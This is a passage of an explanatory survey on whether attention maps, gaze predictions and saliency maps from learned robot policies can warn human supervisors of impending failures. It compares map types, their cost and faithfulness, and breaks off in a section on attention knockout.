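# Predicted attention as a warning signal for people supervising learned robot policies

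## The proposal and what it assumes

A learned policy is a neural network trained, through human demonstrations or reward, to turn camera images and other inputs into robot actions. Such policies still fail, especially in situations unlike those in their training, so a person, called the supervisor, often watches them run. Any stop, correction or takeover by the supervisor is an intervention. Some learned policies can also show the supervisor an attention map, which is any picture of how much weight each part of the camera image gets. In 2021 a group of drone researchers suggested that such a map could work as an early warning. If the policy's attention falls where the supervisor would not expect it, the policy may be about to fail, and there may still be time to intervene.

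### The drone study

Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) made this suggestion in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, though their main aim was to find a better way to teach a drone to fly. They started from behaviour cloning, the simplest form of learning from a demonstrator. A person flies the drone while a computer stores each camera frame with the joystick command given at that moment, and a network learns to output the command when it receives the frame. The joystick record leaves out much of what the pilot was doing, such as searching the scene or checking a nearby tree. An eye tracker, a sensor that works out from pictures of a person's eyes where on a screen they are looking, recovers some of this.

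The network has a shared trunk that turns each frame into a set of features, which feed two branches. One branch, the action head, produces flight commands. The other, the gaze head, predicts where the demonstrator would be looking. The gaze head outputs a single point, so a supervisor would see a dot on the video rather than a heatmap.

Both heads train together. The group rewrote the paper in 2023 under a new title, and the rewrite, by Thakur, Sunbeam and colleagues (2023), *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, sets out the loss (the quantity that training drives down) as a weighted sum:

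total loss = λ₁ × gaze error + λ₂ × action error

The action error is the squared distance between the network's command and the pilot's, averaged over all training frames. The gaze error is the same average for the predicted and recorded gaze points. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each error counts. Since both errors adjust the same trunk, its features have to carry information about what the pilot looked at, which is meant to help the action head too.

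For the 2021 experiment, the team used 200 demonstrations from a simulated forest in which the drone had to find a vehicle and fly to it. They trained each kind of policy six times, with different random starting values, and tested the results in 20 configurations. Policies without gaze completed the task 16.8% of the time, and policies with gaze 30.5%. Both kinds collided about equally often, so the gain seems to have come from flights that would otherwise have ended with neither an arrival nor a crash. The relative improvement is large, but the baseline was weak, and about seven in ten flights still failed with gaze.

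The gaze head also reproduced four habits of the human pilot. Early in a flight, when the vehicle was out of sight, gaze moved to one side of the image before the drone turned that way. On the final approach, gaze settled on the vehicle. It jumped quickly between obstacles when several were in the way, and it stayed on a single obstacle when the drone was close to it. A warning is conceivable only because the dot moves before the drone turns. But the jumps between obstacles could make the dot hard to interpret, because a point that looks misplaced for a frame or two may be an ordinary glance.

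Thakur and colleagues use example frames as evidence that the gaze head learned these habits, but they don't report how far the predicted points lay from the real ones. The frames come from the human demonstrations and show the predicted point alongside the pilot's own. A supervisor would need to know how the predicted point behaves when the policy is flying, especially when it is flying badly.

### What became of the suggestion

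Bera and colleagues suggested the warning signal under limitations and future work. A person training the drone has some idea where its gaze should fall, so a predicted gaze that falls elsewhere may warn of undesirable behaviour. The experiment did not test this idea because no supervisor took part.

The 2023 version drops the proposal without testing it. For future work, Thakur and colleagues list other environments, physical robots, further kinds of learning, and extra human inputs such as natural language. They also add a new experiment, with 90 demonstrations from a single pilot and 50 test flights from ten starting points. The policy with gaze reached a parked vehicle in 80% of flights and collided in 20%, compared with 40% and 58% for plain behaviour cloning. When the vehicle drove along a path, which no demonstration had shown, the completion rates were 40% with gaze and 30% without.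 Each of these two rates has a standard error of about 12 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The experiment's design differs from the one used in 2021, so the two sets of percentages should not be read as a trend.

The training method has spread further than the warning idea, and is now used in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to a system called RT-2 and describe the usual recipe as fine-tuning a model already trained on images and text from the web so that it outputs actions. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) divides such a policy into three parts. An encoder turns the image into tokens, a backbone processes image and word tokens together,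 and an action head decodes the result into movements.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, kept the two-part loss but changed the gaze term. It now penalizes the model when its internal attention over the patches of an image differs from the distribution of human gaze over the same patches, rather than training it to predict a point. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so the gaze came from another network that predicts it. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, then repeated the experiment with real gaze from 20 people operating a two-armed robot, over 12,000 demonstrations. Success across 18 physical tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

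Both projects use gaze only during training. The finished policy has no gaze head, so anyone who wants a display has to use the model's internal attention instead. Pani and Yang write that the resulting pictures enhance trust in the robot, but they set out to test hypotheses about learning speed, transfer to other tasks and resistance to visual disturbance. Their hypotheses do not cover whether the pictures change, or should change, anyone's trust.

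### The supervisor's side

How useful a warning is depends on what the supervisor can do with it. *Q-OIL* (2026), a method by which robot arms learn from human interventions, shows fairly well what the supervisor's job involves. The policy controls the arm by default, and the supervisor takes over with a hand controller when the robot is likely to fail, gets stuck or stops making progress. Anyone can see that a robot is stuck, but the supervisor has to predict when it is likely to fail, and an attention map would have to improve that prediction.

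Interventions also vary in size. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which deals with dexterous robot hands controlled by VLA models, distinguishes a full takeover, for recovering from serious trouble, from shared control, where the policy stays in charge and the person adds small corrections. An early warning might allow a small correction in cases where a late one would force a takeover. The supervisor may also have little time to look. *Attune* (2026), a tool for studying where robot operators direct their attention, addresses people who watch several robots at once. For them, an extra picture for each robot adds to what they must monitor.

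### Three claims in one

The 2021 suggestion sounds like a single idea, but it needs three things to be true:

1. The map shows what the policy's actions depend on.
2. Departures from the expected map come before failures.
3. A person who sees the map anticipates failures better than a person who sees only the robot and its camera view.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others.

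The drone network does not enforce the assumed dependence between the gaze dot and the flight command. The two heads share features, but the action head never receives the gaze head's output, and training pushes the gaze head to match the pilot's eyes whichever features the action head uses. In the 2023 design, the vehicle stood in the same place in every demonstration, so a policy could in principle steer by the rocks and trees around it while the gaze head still put its dot on the vehicle. Some flights succeeded when the vehicle was moving, which is evidence against the policy steering only by the surroundings. Completion also halved in those flights, though a moving target is harder in any case.

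A designer could feed the gaze prediction into the policy as an input, as an earlier method called AGIL does. In the comparison by Thakur and colleagues, AGIL completed only 10% of flights to the parked vehicle, which they attributed to its need for more demonstrations. The issue here is faithfulness, the degree to which an attention map shows what the policy's actions depend on. To measure it, one changes the image and checks whether the actions change as expected from the map.

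The claim about failures also depends on whose expectation counts. A departure is a difference between the policy's map and the expected one that exceeds a set threshold. In the 2023 drone study, the gaze head learned from one pilot, so it predicts where that person looks while flying. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compares people's gaze across devices for demonstrating pick-and-place tasks, and found that the choice of device affected the policies trained on that gaze. Gaze from natural demonstrations produced the best policy. Gaze from a leader-follower rig, in which the robot copies a control arm that the person moves, produced the worst. Gaze from devices other than the natural condition occasionally made a policy worse than using no gaze. One explanation the study offers is that useful gaze goes to the goal of the task, while some devices draw the eyes to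 the robot's gripper. A supervisor with free hands may well expect attention to go somewhere other than where a demonstrator looked.

A good policy also doesn't have to attend where people look. Pani and Yang measured how much of the predicted human gaze fell within the ten image patches to which the model gave the most attention. Their training raised this share from 19% to 51%, so about half the gaze still fell outside those patches in a policy that usually succeeds. With the gaze penalty at its strongest setting, average success fell to 41.6%, about half that of the model without gaze training. Pani and colleagues saw a similar drop on their physical robot, where the strongest setting did worse than no gaze training on all six tasks. A supervisor who treated every difference between the model's attention and human gaze as an alarm would probably stop many runs that were going fine.

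A policy can also fail while its predicted attention stays where a supervisor would expect it. A robot may close its gripper too early even though its attention is on the cup. Behaviour cloning is prone to poor predictions in situations missing from the training data, and the gaze head learns from the same data, so its dot might also go astray in those situations. The dot could then warn of trouble even if no action depended on it, though it would be a poor guide to what had gone wrong. But it might instead stay on the nearest plausible object while the drone heads for a tree. Only records of actual failures can show which happens more often.

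The closest evidence about the person supervising comes from *Mirror Eyes*, in which Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) built a robot with a moving head and two eyes on a screen. In one condition the eyes only turned towards objects. In the other they also displayed a mirror image of whatever the robot was looking at. The 33 participants asked the robot to put an object on a plate, watched it work and said "stop" if it went wrong, which the researchers had arranged for it to do in two trials out of three. With the mirror images, participants stopped the faulty actions after 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 seconds without them, and felt better informed about what the robot was processing.

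The researchers programmed the robot's gaze rather than taking it from a learned policy's attention map. The gaze landed on the object the robot was about to grasp, or the plate it was about to use, before the arm moved there. The display was therefore accurate and early by design, yet the average gain was under a second. The baseline robot's eyes also moved, so the comparison may understate what a gaze display adds to a bare robot and its camera view. When the robot was heading for the wrong plate, a few participants stopped it around ten seconds sooner than people did without the mirror images. Most appeared to notice the wrong glance but waited until the arm's movement confirmed the mistake. Krüger and colleagues suggest that people could see what the robot was looking at without knowing why, since a glance can mean scanning the table as well as preparing to act. They expect more early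 stops once people get used to the display. Each participant had spent only about five minutes with each version of the eyes, and nobody had told them what the eyes were for.

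## Choosing which attention map to show

Krüger and colleagues programmed their robot's eyes, so they knew exactly what the display meant. With a learned policy, the designer first has to choose an attention map from at least five possible sources. The maps can differ for the same camera frame because they measure different things.

Whether a map suits live supervision also depends on how much computation it adds while the robot runs, since a map that arrives after a failure is useless as a warning. It also matters whether the policy uses the map to compute its actions. If it does, moving the map's bright spot from the cup to the kettle inside the running policy could change the robot's movements. A map that the policy doesn't use is a side output, and it can look sensible while the robot does something else. Even a map that the policy uses may be unfaithful, because the policy can have other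 routes from its inputs to its actions.

### A separate gaze head

The dot in the drone study is a side output, so moving it would not change the flight. In the network that Bera and colleagues built, the shared trunk ends in 128 numbers, which go to both branches. One branch, the gaze head, passes them through a layer of 32 units and outputs two values between 0 and 1, the dot's horizontal and vertical position.

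The gaze head adds almost no computation when the policy runs. Its layer sizes imply about 4,200 weights, very few compared with those in the pretrained image network that the policy already runs on every frame.

The dot marks where a demonstrator would probably look, which leaves out much of what the drone senses. The trunk receives 484 features from the colour video, 512 from depth images and 16 from motion sensors. Any of these could cause a turn, and a dot on the video doesn't show which one did. However, people already have some idea of where a person would look in a given scene, so they can check the dot against it. How well the head predicts gaze depends partly on the demonstrations. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* suggests that gaze spread over several objects may be harder to predict accurately.

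### Gaze that controls what the policy sees

A designer can make a policy's actions depend on the gaze point by using that point to select which part of the image the policy receives in detail. This imitates the fovea, the small central area of the human retina where vision is sharpest. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built such a policy for a robot with two working arms and a third that carries the camera. The demonstrator wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker, steered the working arms by hand and moved the camera by turning their head. The computer recorded the gaze point along with the images and movements.

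Nobody wears the headset when the policy runs, so the policy has to predict the gaze point. It then divides the image into 20 patches, small and dense around that point and larger towards the edges. It scales the larger patches down to the size of the small ones, so the outer parts of the image lose detail. A uniform grid of small patches would need 324 to cover the same area.

Chuang and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the gaze point. In the two-stage version, a separate network turns a shrunken copy of the image into a heatmap and then a single point, before the policy computes its actions. In the end-to-end version, the policy outputs future gaze points together with arm movements, and the predicted gaze is used to sharpen the next image. The first image has no earlier prediction, so gaze starts at the centre.

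The end-to-end policy took 88 milliseconds to compute action sequences for a batch of 64 inputs and the two-stage policy took 106, compared with 335 for the fine grid. A coarse grid of 20 equal patches took 89, so the speedup comes from using fewer patches rather than from gaze itself. A single robot sends one input at a time, so the speedup in live use may be different.

The effect on success is mixed. With pretrained image encoders, the two-stage policy threaded a simulated needle in 92% of attempts, compared with 84% for the fine grid, and poured from a test tube in 92%, compared with 68%. The advantage disappeared on the physical robot, where the two-stage policy put a ball through a hoop in 62% of attempts and a toothbrush in a hole in 18%, compared with 64% and 24% for the fine grid. With 50 attempts per figure, these differences could be noise. Pani and Yang also tried a simple version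 of foveated vision in a VLA model, and success on LIBERO-Spatial, the part of LIBERO that tests spatial relations, fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suspect that blurring the edges removed useful context, such as the shape of the table.

The gaze point is useful to a supervisor because a misplaced one can itself cause a failure. If it lands on the wrong object, the policy gets a poor view of the right one. Chuang and colleagues saw signs of this when they scattered unfamiliar objects around the test tube. Without pretraining, the two-stage policy's success fell from 84% to 38%, while the end-to-end policy's fell only from 78% to 68%. They attribute the difference to the extra objects pulling the two-stage gaze off target, but they don't report how many failures involved this. The end-to-end policy had trouble with a task where gaze had to move from a package to a small hook near the edge of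 the image. The hook fell in the blurred area, which made it hard to find.

Newer designs change when the gaze takes effect and how it looks to a person. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes a VLA model that outputs a box around the area where it will work eight actions later. Separate heads produce the box and the actions, so the box doesn't affect those eight actions, but it does determine which part of the next image the policy receives in high resolution. A supervisor who saw a badly placed box would therefore have a short time to react before the policy acted on the resulting crop.

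*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) used no human gaze data. One part of the system learned to point two virtual eyes at any object on a list for the task. Another part, the target selector, learned by trial and error which object to choose at each stage. It earned more reward when the resulting view helped the arm policy predict the demonstrator's movements. The system matched a policy with added wrist cameras when those cameras had a clear view (69% success against 64%) and did better when held objects blocked them (48% against 22%).

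A display could show the selector's output as a word, such as "marker" or "bag", which is easier to check than a heatmap. But the selector chooses based on the robot's readings of its own position, without using the image, so the word might follow the usual order of the task even after something in the scene had gone wrong. The direction of the eyes would then be more informative, since the part that aims them does use the image.

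In all these systems, the robot's actions depend on the gaze point, but the policy has other inputs too. Chuang and colleagues' policy, for example, also receives the robot's joint angles and a coarse view of the surroundings. A sharp view of a cup therefore does not prove that the policy is using information about the cup to choose its actions.

### Raw attention weights

VLA models already contain numbers that look like a map. A transformer, the type of network inside them, represents the image as tokens, one for each patch, alongside tokens for the words of the instruction and for the actions it is computing. Attention weights set how much each token draws on each other token. To compute them, the network gives the token that is gathering information a list of numbers called a query, q, and gives every token it can draw on a list called a key, k. The weight on patch j is

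aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

where q · kⱼ is a score for how well query and key match, d is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the comparison. This formula is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. With three patches whose scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies the content of each token by its weight and adds up the results. Actions do pass through these numbers, because changing a weight changes what the later layers receive.

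A transformer produces many attention maps because it repeats the calculation in every layer and runs several copies in parallel within each layer. These copies are called attention heads and are unrelated to the gaze head. To show a single map, a designer has to choose a layer, an attention head and a query token.

#### Layer

The same image can give a neat map in one layer and a scattered one in another. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) found that attention in the shallow layers of a robot policy's 12-layer image encoder tended to focus on hands and objects, while attention in the deeper layers was more dispersed. *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports that hiding the task-relevant image tokens in early layers of the language part of a VLA model sharply increased the error in the predicted actions. Pani and Yang chose the last layer, arguing that it combines the image and the instruction most fully.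 These results come from different parts of different models, so there is no reason to expect one layer number to work for all of them.

#### Attention head

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads that show which object π0.5, a widely used VLA model, is about to approach. They ran four simulated episodes and measured how much attention each head gave to the correct object at each stage. Only a few heads gave a strong signal, and the best was head 3 in layer 12. Averaging all the heads would dilute that signal. But the search requires episodes in which the correct object is known, and a designer would have to repeat it for another model.

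*LatBot* (2025) uses a riskier rule, displaying the map with the lowest spatial entropy (the most concentrated one) from any layer or head. That is reasonable for testing whether the model can locate an object at all, but it would be a poor rule for a live display. A policy whose attention was mostly scattered might still have one concentrated map, and the display would show that one.

#### Query token

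The map also depends on which tokens' attention it shows. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects from their training positions and gave π0.5 the usual instructions. Attention from the tokens for the object's name followed the object. When they moved a wine bottle, for example, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. But in a separate test on five tasks, the gripper closed on the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes, and it usually went to the old position. A supervisor watching the name-token map would have been reassured while the arm was going wrong.

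Attention from the action tokens is a more natural choice, since those tokens produce the movement, but it isn't sufficient either. Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens from drawing directly on the instruction, so it could reach them only through the image. By a stricter count than the one above, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 out of 200, while the action tokens' attention to that object hardly changed. The instruction had been steering the arm towards the object's old position, and a map of attention over the image could not show this. If the designer calculates the softmax over image patches alone, as Park and colleagues do, the weights add up to 1 even when the image as a whole has little influence on the action.

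Supervisors have to learn to read even a well-chosen map. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that the strongest action attention matched the robot and object together better than the object alone, so a bright gripper is normal. It also found that π0.5 spreads its attention broadly, while OpenVLA, another VLA model, concentrates it on fewer patches. A supervisor used to OpenVLA might mistake π0.5's normal map for a sign of confusion. In a task that involved turning on a stove and then placing a coffee pot on it, attention also moved from the stove to the pot as the robot progressed.

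#### Cost

Park and colleagues' system reads one attention head in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 for a full run of the policy, because it recalculates only the weights it needs from numbers the policy has already computed. To convert the heatmap into the name of an object, the system also has to find and track the objects in the scene, which adds about 38 milliseconds.

They found single frames noisy, so they add up attention over several recent frames and accept a target only when its total exceeds the next object's by a clear margin. A supervisor's display would probably need similar smoothing, which would add some delay. Their policy also computes eight actions at a time, so at 20 actions per second a new map would arrive about every 0.4 seconds.

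### Attention weights trained towards human gaze

Raw attention often looks scattered to a person. The gaze penalty that Pani and Yang used in training is meant to sharpen it. Their gaze-prediction network first produces a heatmap for each camera image, which they average over neighbouring frames and convert into shares for the same 256 patches that the model uses. The shares add up to 1, as the attention weights do, so the two can be compared with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

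gaze penalty = λ × Σⱼ Gⱼ × log(Gⱼ / aⱼ)

Here Gⱼ is the share of human gaze on patch j, aⱼ is the model's attention to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes this penalty plus the usual action error. If all the gaze falls on one patch, the sum reduces to −log(aⱼ), which is about 0.7 when the model gives that patch half its attention and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. The penalty is largest for patches that people looked at and the model gave little attention. Attention to a patch that people ignored adds nothing directly to the penalty, but it leaves less for the patches they looked at.

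The gains on LIBERO came from a light penalty (λ = 0.001), which raised success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.9% to 95.5%. At λ = 0.01, average success over four LIBERO suites was 82.2%, about the same as without the penalty, and at λ = 10 success fell to 41.6%. The effect also depends on which layers the penalty acts on. When Pani and Yang applied it to attention averaged over all layers, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 87.0%, only slightly above the baseline.

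The content of the gaze seems to matter as well, because training towards a uniform map, with equal gaze on every patch, reduced success on LIBERO-Spatial to 57.1%. Pani and colleagues found the same on physical robots with GazeAct, their dataset of operators' recorded gaze. On six of the 18 tasks in which gaze training had raised success, they compared different targets for the model's attention:

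| Target for attention during training | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention to every patch | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze of the operators | 73.5% |

So pushing attention into just any pattern doesn't help, and real gaze does better than predicted gaze.

The gaze data came from an operator who watched one camera view at a time on a screen with an eye tracker that took 300 readings a second. But the policy uses several cameras, so the team had to work out where each gaze point lay in the other views. They estimated this from depth and camera position, then corrected the estimate by matching visual details between images. In a check of 300 frames, the transferred point lay 1.36 patches from the spot a person had marked, compared with 2.57 without the correction. On five tasks, the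 transfer worked for 71% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left. When it fails, the method uses the centre of the image as the target. A bright centre in a wrist-camera map might therefore reflect this default used in training and have little to do with the task.

The penalty adds no computation while the robot runs, and displaying the attention takes about as much computation as displaying any other attention weights. It is less clear whether actions pass through the map. Both projects combine the whole instruction into a single query and compute its attention over the image. According to their descriptions, the action tokens use their own queries to draw on the image and the words. The penalty can still affect actions, because it reshapes features that the action tokens use. But the displayed map is closer to the name-token map of Zhang and colleagues, which stayed on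 the right object while the arm went to the wrong place. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment on a gaze-trained model. Such a model might do better, since its success rate rose, but a map trained to resemble human gaze could also keep resembling it when the policy fails.

The appendix also contains no test of Pani and Yang's claim that their maps enhance trust. Participants watched videos of simulated tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers used the recordings to improve and check the gaze predictor. Nobody supervised a robot with the map, judged a policy by it or reported how much they trusted it. The appendix does show one failure, in which the robot should have picked up a bowl but attention fell mainly on a cabinet handle. A supervisor might well have noticed that, but the researchers chose the example and give no count of failures in which attention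 looked normal.

### Perturbation saliency

A designer can also compute an attention map from outside the policy, by changing parts of the image and measuring how the policy's output responds. This is called a saliency map. If hiding the cup changes the action, the action depended on the cup. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents a version for networks that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward.

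Their method takes one frame and blurs a small area around the point (i, j). The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The frame therefore stays sharp except near that point. They chose blur because a grey square would add a new colour and new edges, and the network might react to those. They then run the network on both frames and compare the outputs:

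saliency(i, j) = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π stands for the scores the network gives the possible actions, just before it converts them into probabilities. The squared double bars mean subtracting one list of scores from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. Repeating this across the frame gives a map that is bright wherever blurring changes the scores a lot.

The method is slow because it reruns the network for every sampled point. Greydanus and colleagues sampled a point every 5 pixels in game frames of 80 by 80 pixels, which requires 16 × 16 = 256 extra runs per frame. This is tolerable for a small game-playing network, especially on recorded games. If each run took the 243 milliseconds that Park and colleagues measured for π0.5, one map would take about a minute when computed one run at a time.

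Running many altered images together on a graphics processor saves time, but not enough for live use. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applied a related method to a VLA model with three camera views. Covering every patch separately would take 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 runs per step, so it used 100 masks that each hide many patches at once. One map still took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal run of the policy. The policy could run about 65 times in that period, and a failure could be over before the map appeared. Faster computers will shorten the delay, but each map will always need many runs of the policy.

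Models such as π0.5 compute each sequence of actions starting from random noise. The runs on the original and altered images have to start from the same noise, or part of the difference between their actions will be due to chance.

A saliency map is made outside the policy and plays no part in producing its actions. Of the five maps, it is still the most direct measure of how the action depends on the image, because it shows what happens to the action when part of the image changes. It can miss a dependence if either of two objects gives the policy the information it needs, since blurring one of them may then change nothing. The result also holds only for the kind of change tested, so blurring a cup may not have the same effect as removing it.

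The map may also look odd when the policy is doing well. One of the networks in the 2018 study beat the built-in opponent in Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the network's saliency was almost entirely on its own paddle, not the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. A supervisor who expected attention on the ball would have raised an alarm while the network was winning. The alarm would still have pointed to a real weakness, because the strategy might fail against a different opponent.

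*ActGaze* (2026) proposes a compromise between this method and the gaze head. It trains a gaze head using deliberate changes to the image, so that the head learns to mark the patches that matter for the action instead of the places where a person would look. The head outputs one map across all the camera views, which can show attention moving from one camera to another. Predicting this map should be much faster than repeating the image changes on every frame. But the map is still a prediction, and it could be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where a supervisor needs it most.

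### Matching the map to the job

Action-token attention from one or a few tested heads is the most practical starting point for a live display on an existing VLA model. It is fast, needs no retraining, and comes from the part of the model that produces the movement. Perturbation saliency is too slow to show live, but it can be used beforehand to check the chosen heads on recorded runs. For a policy built from scratch, gaze that controls the input is a stronger option if the task tolerates blurred surroundings.

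| Map | What it measures | Extra cost while the robot runs | Do actions pass through it? | What speaks for it in live supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gaze head | Where a demonstrator would probably look | Almost none | No | A simple dot that people can compare with their own expectations |
| Gaze that controls the input | Where the policy will receive a detailed image | Can be lower than for a policy with a fine grid | Yes, though other inputs remain | A misplaced point can cause a failure, and may be visible beforehand |
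| Raw attention weights | How much a chosen token draws on each patch | Under 1 millisecond for one head of π0.5 | Yes, alongside many other weights | Works with an existing VLA model |
| Attention trained towards human gaze | How the instruction relates to each patch, after training towards gaze | About the same as raw attention | Only indirectly, for the map that the two projects display | Easier to read, and light training also raised success |
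| Perturbation saliency | How much the action changes when part of the image changes | 256 extra runs per frame in the game study; about 5 seconds per map for a VLA model | No, but it tests dependence directly | Too slow for a live display; useful for checking a faster map in advance |

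## Testing whether the policy depends on what the map shows

A gaze head can predict human gaze accurately even if the policy bases its actions on other information. In the drone network, the two heads share features, but the loss doesn't require them to use the same ones. If some features encode the vehicle's position and others encode the layout of the trees, the predicted gaze could depend only on the vehicle and the flight command only on the trees.

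Accurate gaze prediction is therefore not evidence that a map is faithful. If a map is faithful, changing the part of the image it highlights should change the action, and changing an equally large part it leaves dark should change the action much less. Maps made from attention weights need the same check, even though the model uses those weights to compute its actions. Researchers were already debating whether attention weights are faithful before VLA models existed, using text classifiers.

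### The dispute over attention weights

These networks process a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers for each word. Attention weights set how much each word's list contributes to the prediction. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heatmap over the words and treated the bright words as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Very different attention weights should also lead to a different prediction.

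They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average τ between attention and the deletion measure was about 0.3 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. The deletion measure agreed better with a third measure, based on gradients (how fast the output changes with small changes to the input), than with attention.

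In the other test, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For a review that called a film a "waste of time", the network put much of its attention on "waste" and output 0.01, which means strongly negative. They found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

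A likely reason is that the network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the list for "was" already contains something about "waste". In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with the gradient measure (τ of about 0.65 for film reviews, up from 0.37). VLA models also mix information, so by the later layers the token for one image patch can carry information from other patches and from the instruction. A bright patch may therefore matter because of something elsewhere in the image.

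Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the results on agreement but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted those weights by hand, separately for each text, after disconnecting the attention weights from the part of the network that normally computes them. A film review averages 179 words, and the network reduces them all to one number, so unsurprisingly some other weighting gives the same number. This doesn't show that a trained network would ever produce that weighting. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

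They then proposed their own tests, one of which fixes all the attention weights at the same value and checks whether the network performs worse. On news articles, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. The network didn't need attention for that task, so its attention weights could not explain much. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

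Another test used the learned weights in a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. The learned weights for these notes therefore contained information about which words mattered. On notes about anaemia, though, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the learned ones.

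Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks' attention varied a good deal on some of the diabetes notes. If robot policies behave similarly, retraining a policy could change its normal map even when its performance stays the same.

Neither side studied robots, and their networks had one attention layer, while a VLA model has many. But the equal-weights test is easy to apply to a robot policy. A designer who plans to display a single attention head can set that head's weights over the image to equal values and run the policy again. If the actions barely change, that head is a poor choice for the display.

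### Sanity checks and testable claims

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already proposed simple tests for maps of image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change cannot show what the network learned. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which gave similar pictures even when the upper layers had random weights because it mostly picked out edges in the image. Failing these checks is good reason to reject a map, though a map that passes may still be unfaithful. The drone's gaze dot would fail a version of the first test, because randomizing the weights of the action head would not move the dot.

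Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain networks that play video games. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the network's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 claims were supported by further experiments. Some were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

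They tested a well-known claim that networks learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Networks that play it well often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map can be bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is true, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

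Atrey and colleagues used a version of Breakout that let them edit the game state, and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the paddle and ball to the left, but the original pattern did not return. The tunnel's salience seemed to depend on where things were on the screen, not just on whether there was a tunnel.

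This result applies even to perturbation saliency, Greydanus and colleagues' method, which blurs parts of the frame and measures how the network's output changes. The output did depend on the pixels around the tunnel, but the explanation that the network aims at tunnels was wrong. Anyone who uses such a map has to check both which pixels matter and why.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend this template:

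{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. For a robot, the claim might be that the cup is salient, so the policy has learned to locate it, and as a result the gripper moves to the cup wherever it stands. The obvious test is to move the cup, which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did with several objects. The claim failed for the name-token map. Attention followed the objects, but the gripper usually went to their old positions.

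Another experiment, on the maze game Amidar, is more worrying for anyone who wants a warning signal. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The network did worse, usually because the player died early, so the score did influence its play. But the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern, and the map gave little sign that the network was playing worse, even though it had correctly marked the score as important.

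### Blocking attention inside robot policies

*VLA-Trace* brings this kind of test to VLA models with a method called attention knockout. Before the softmax turns scores into weights, it adds a term M to each score:

weights = softmax(q · k / √d + M)

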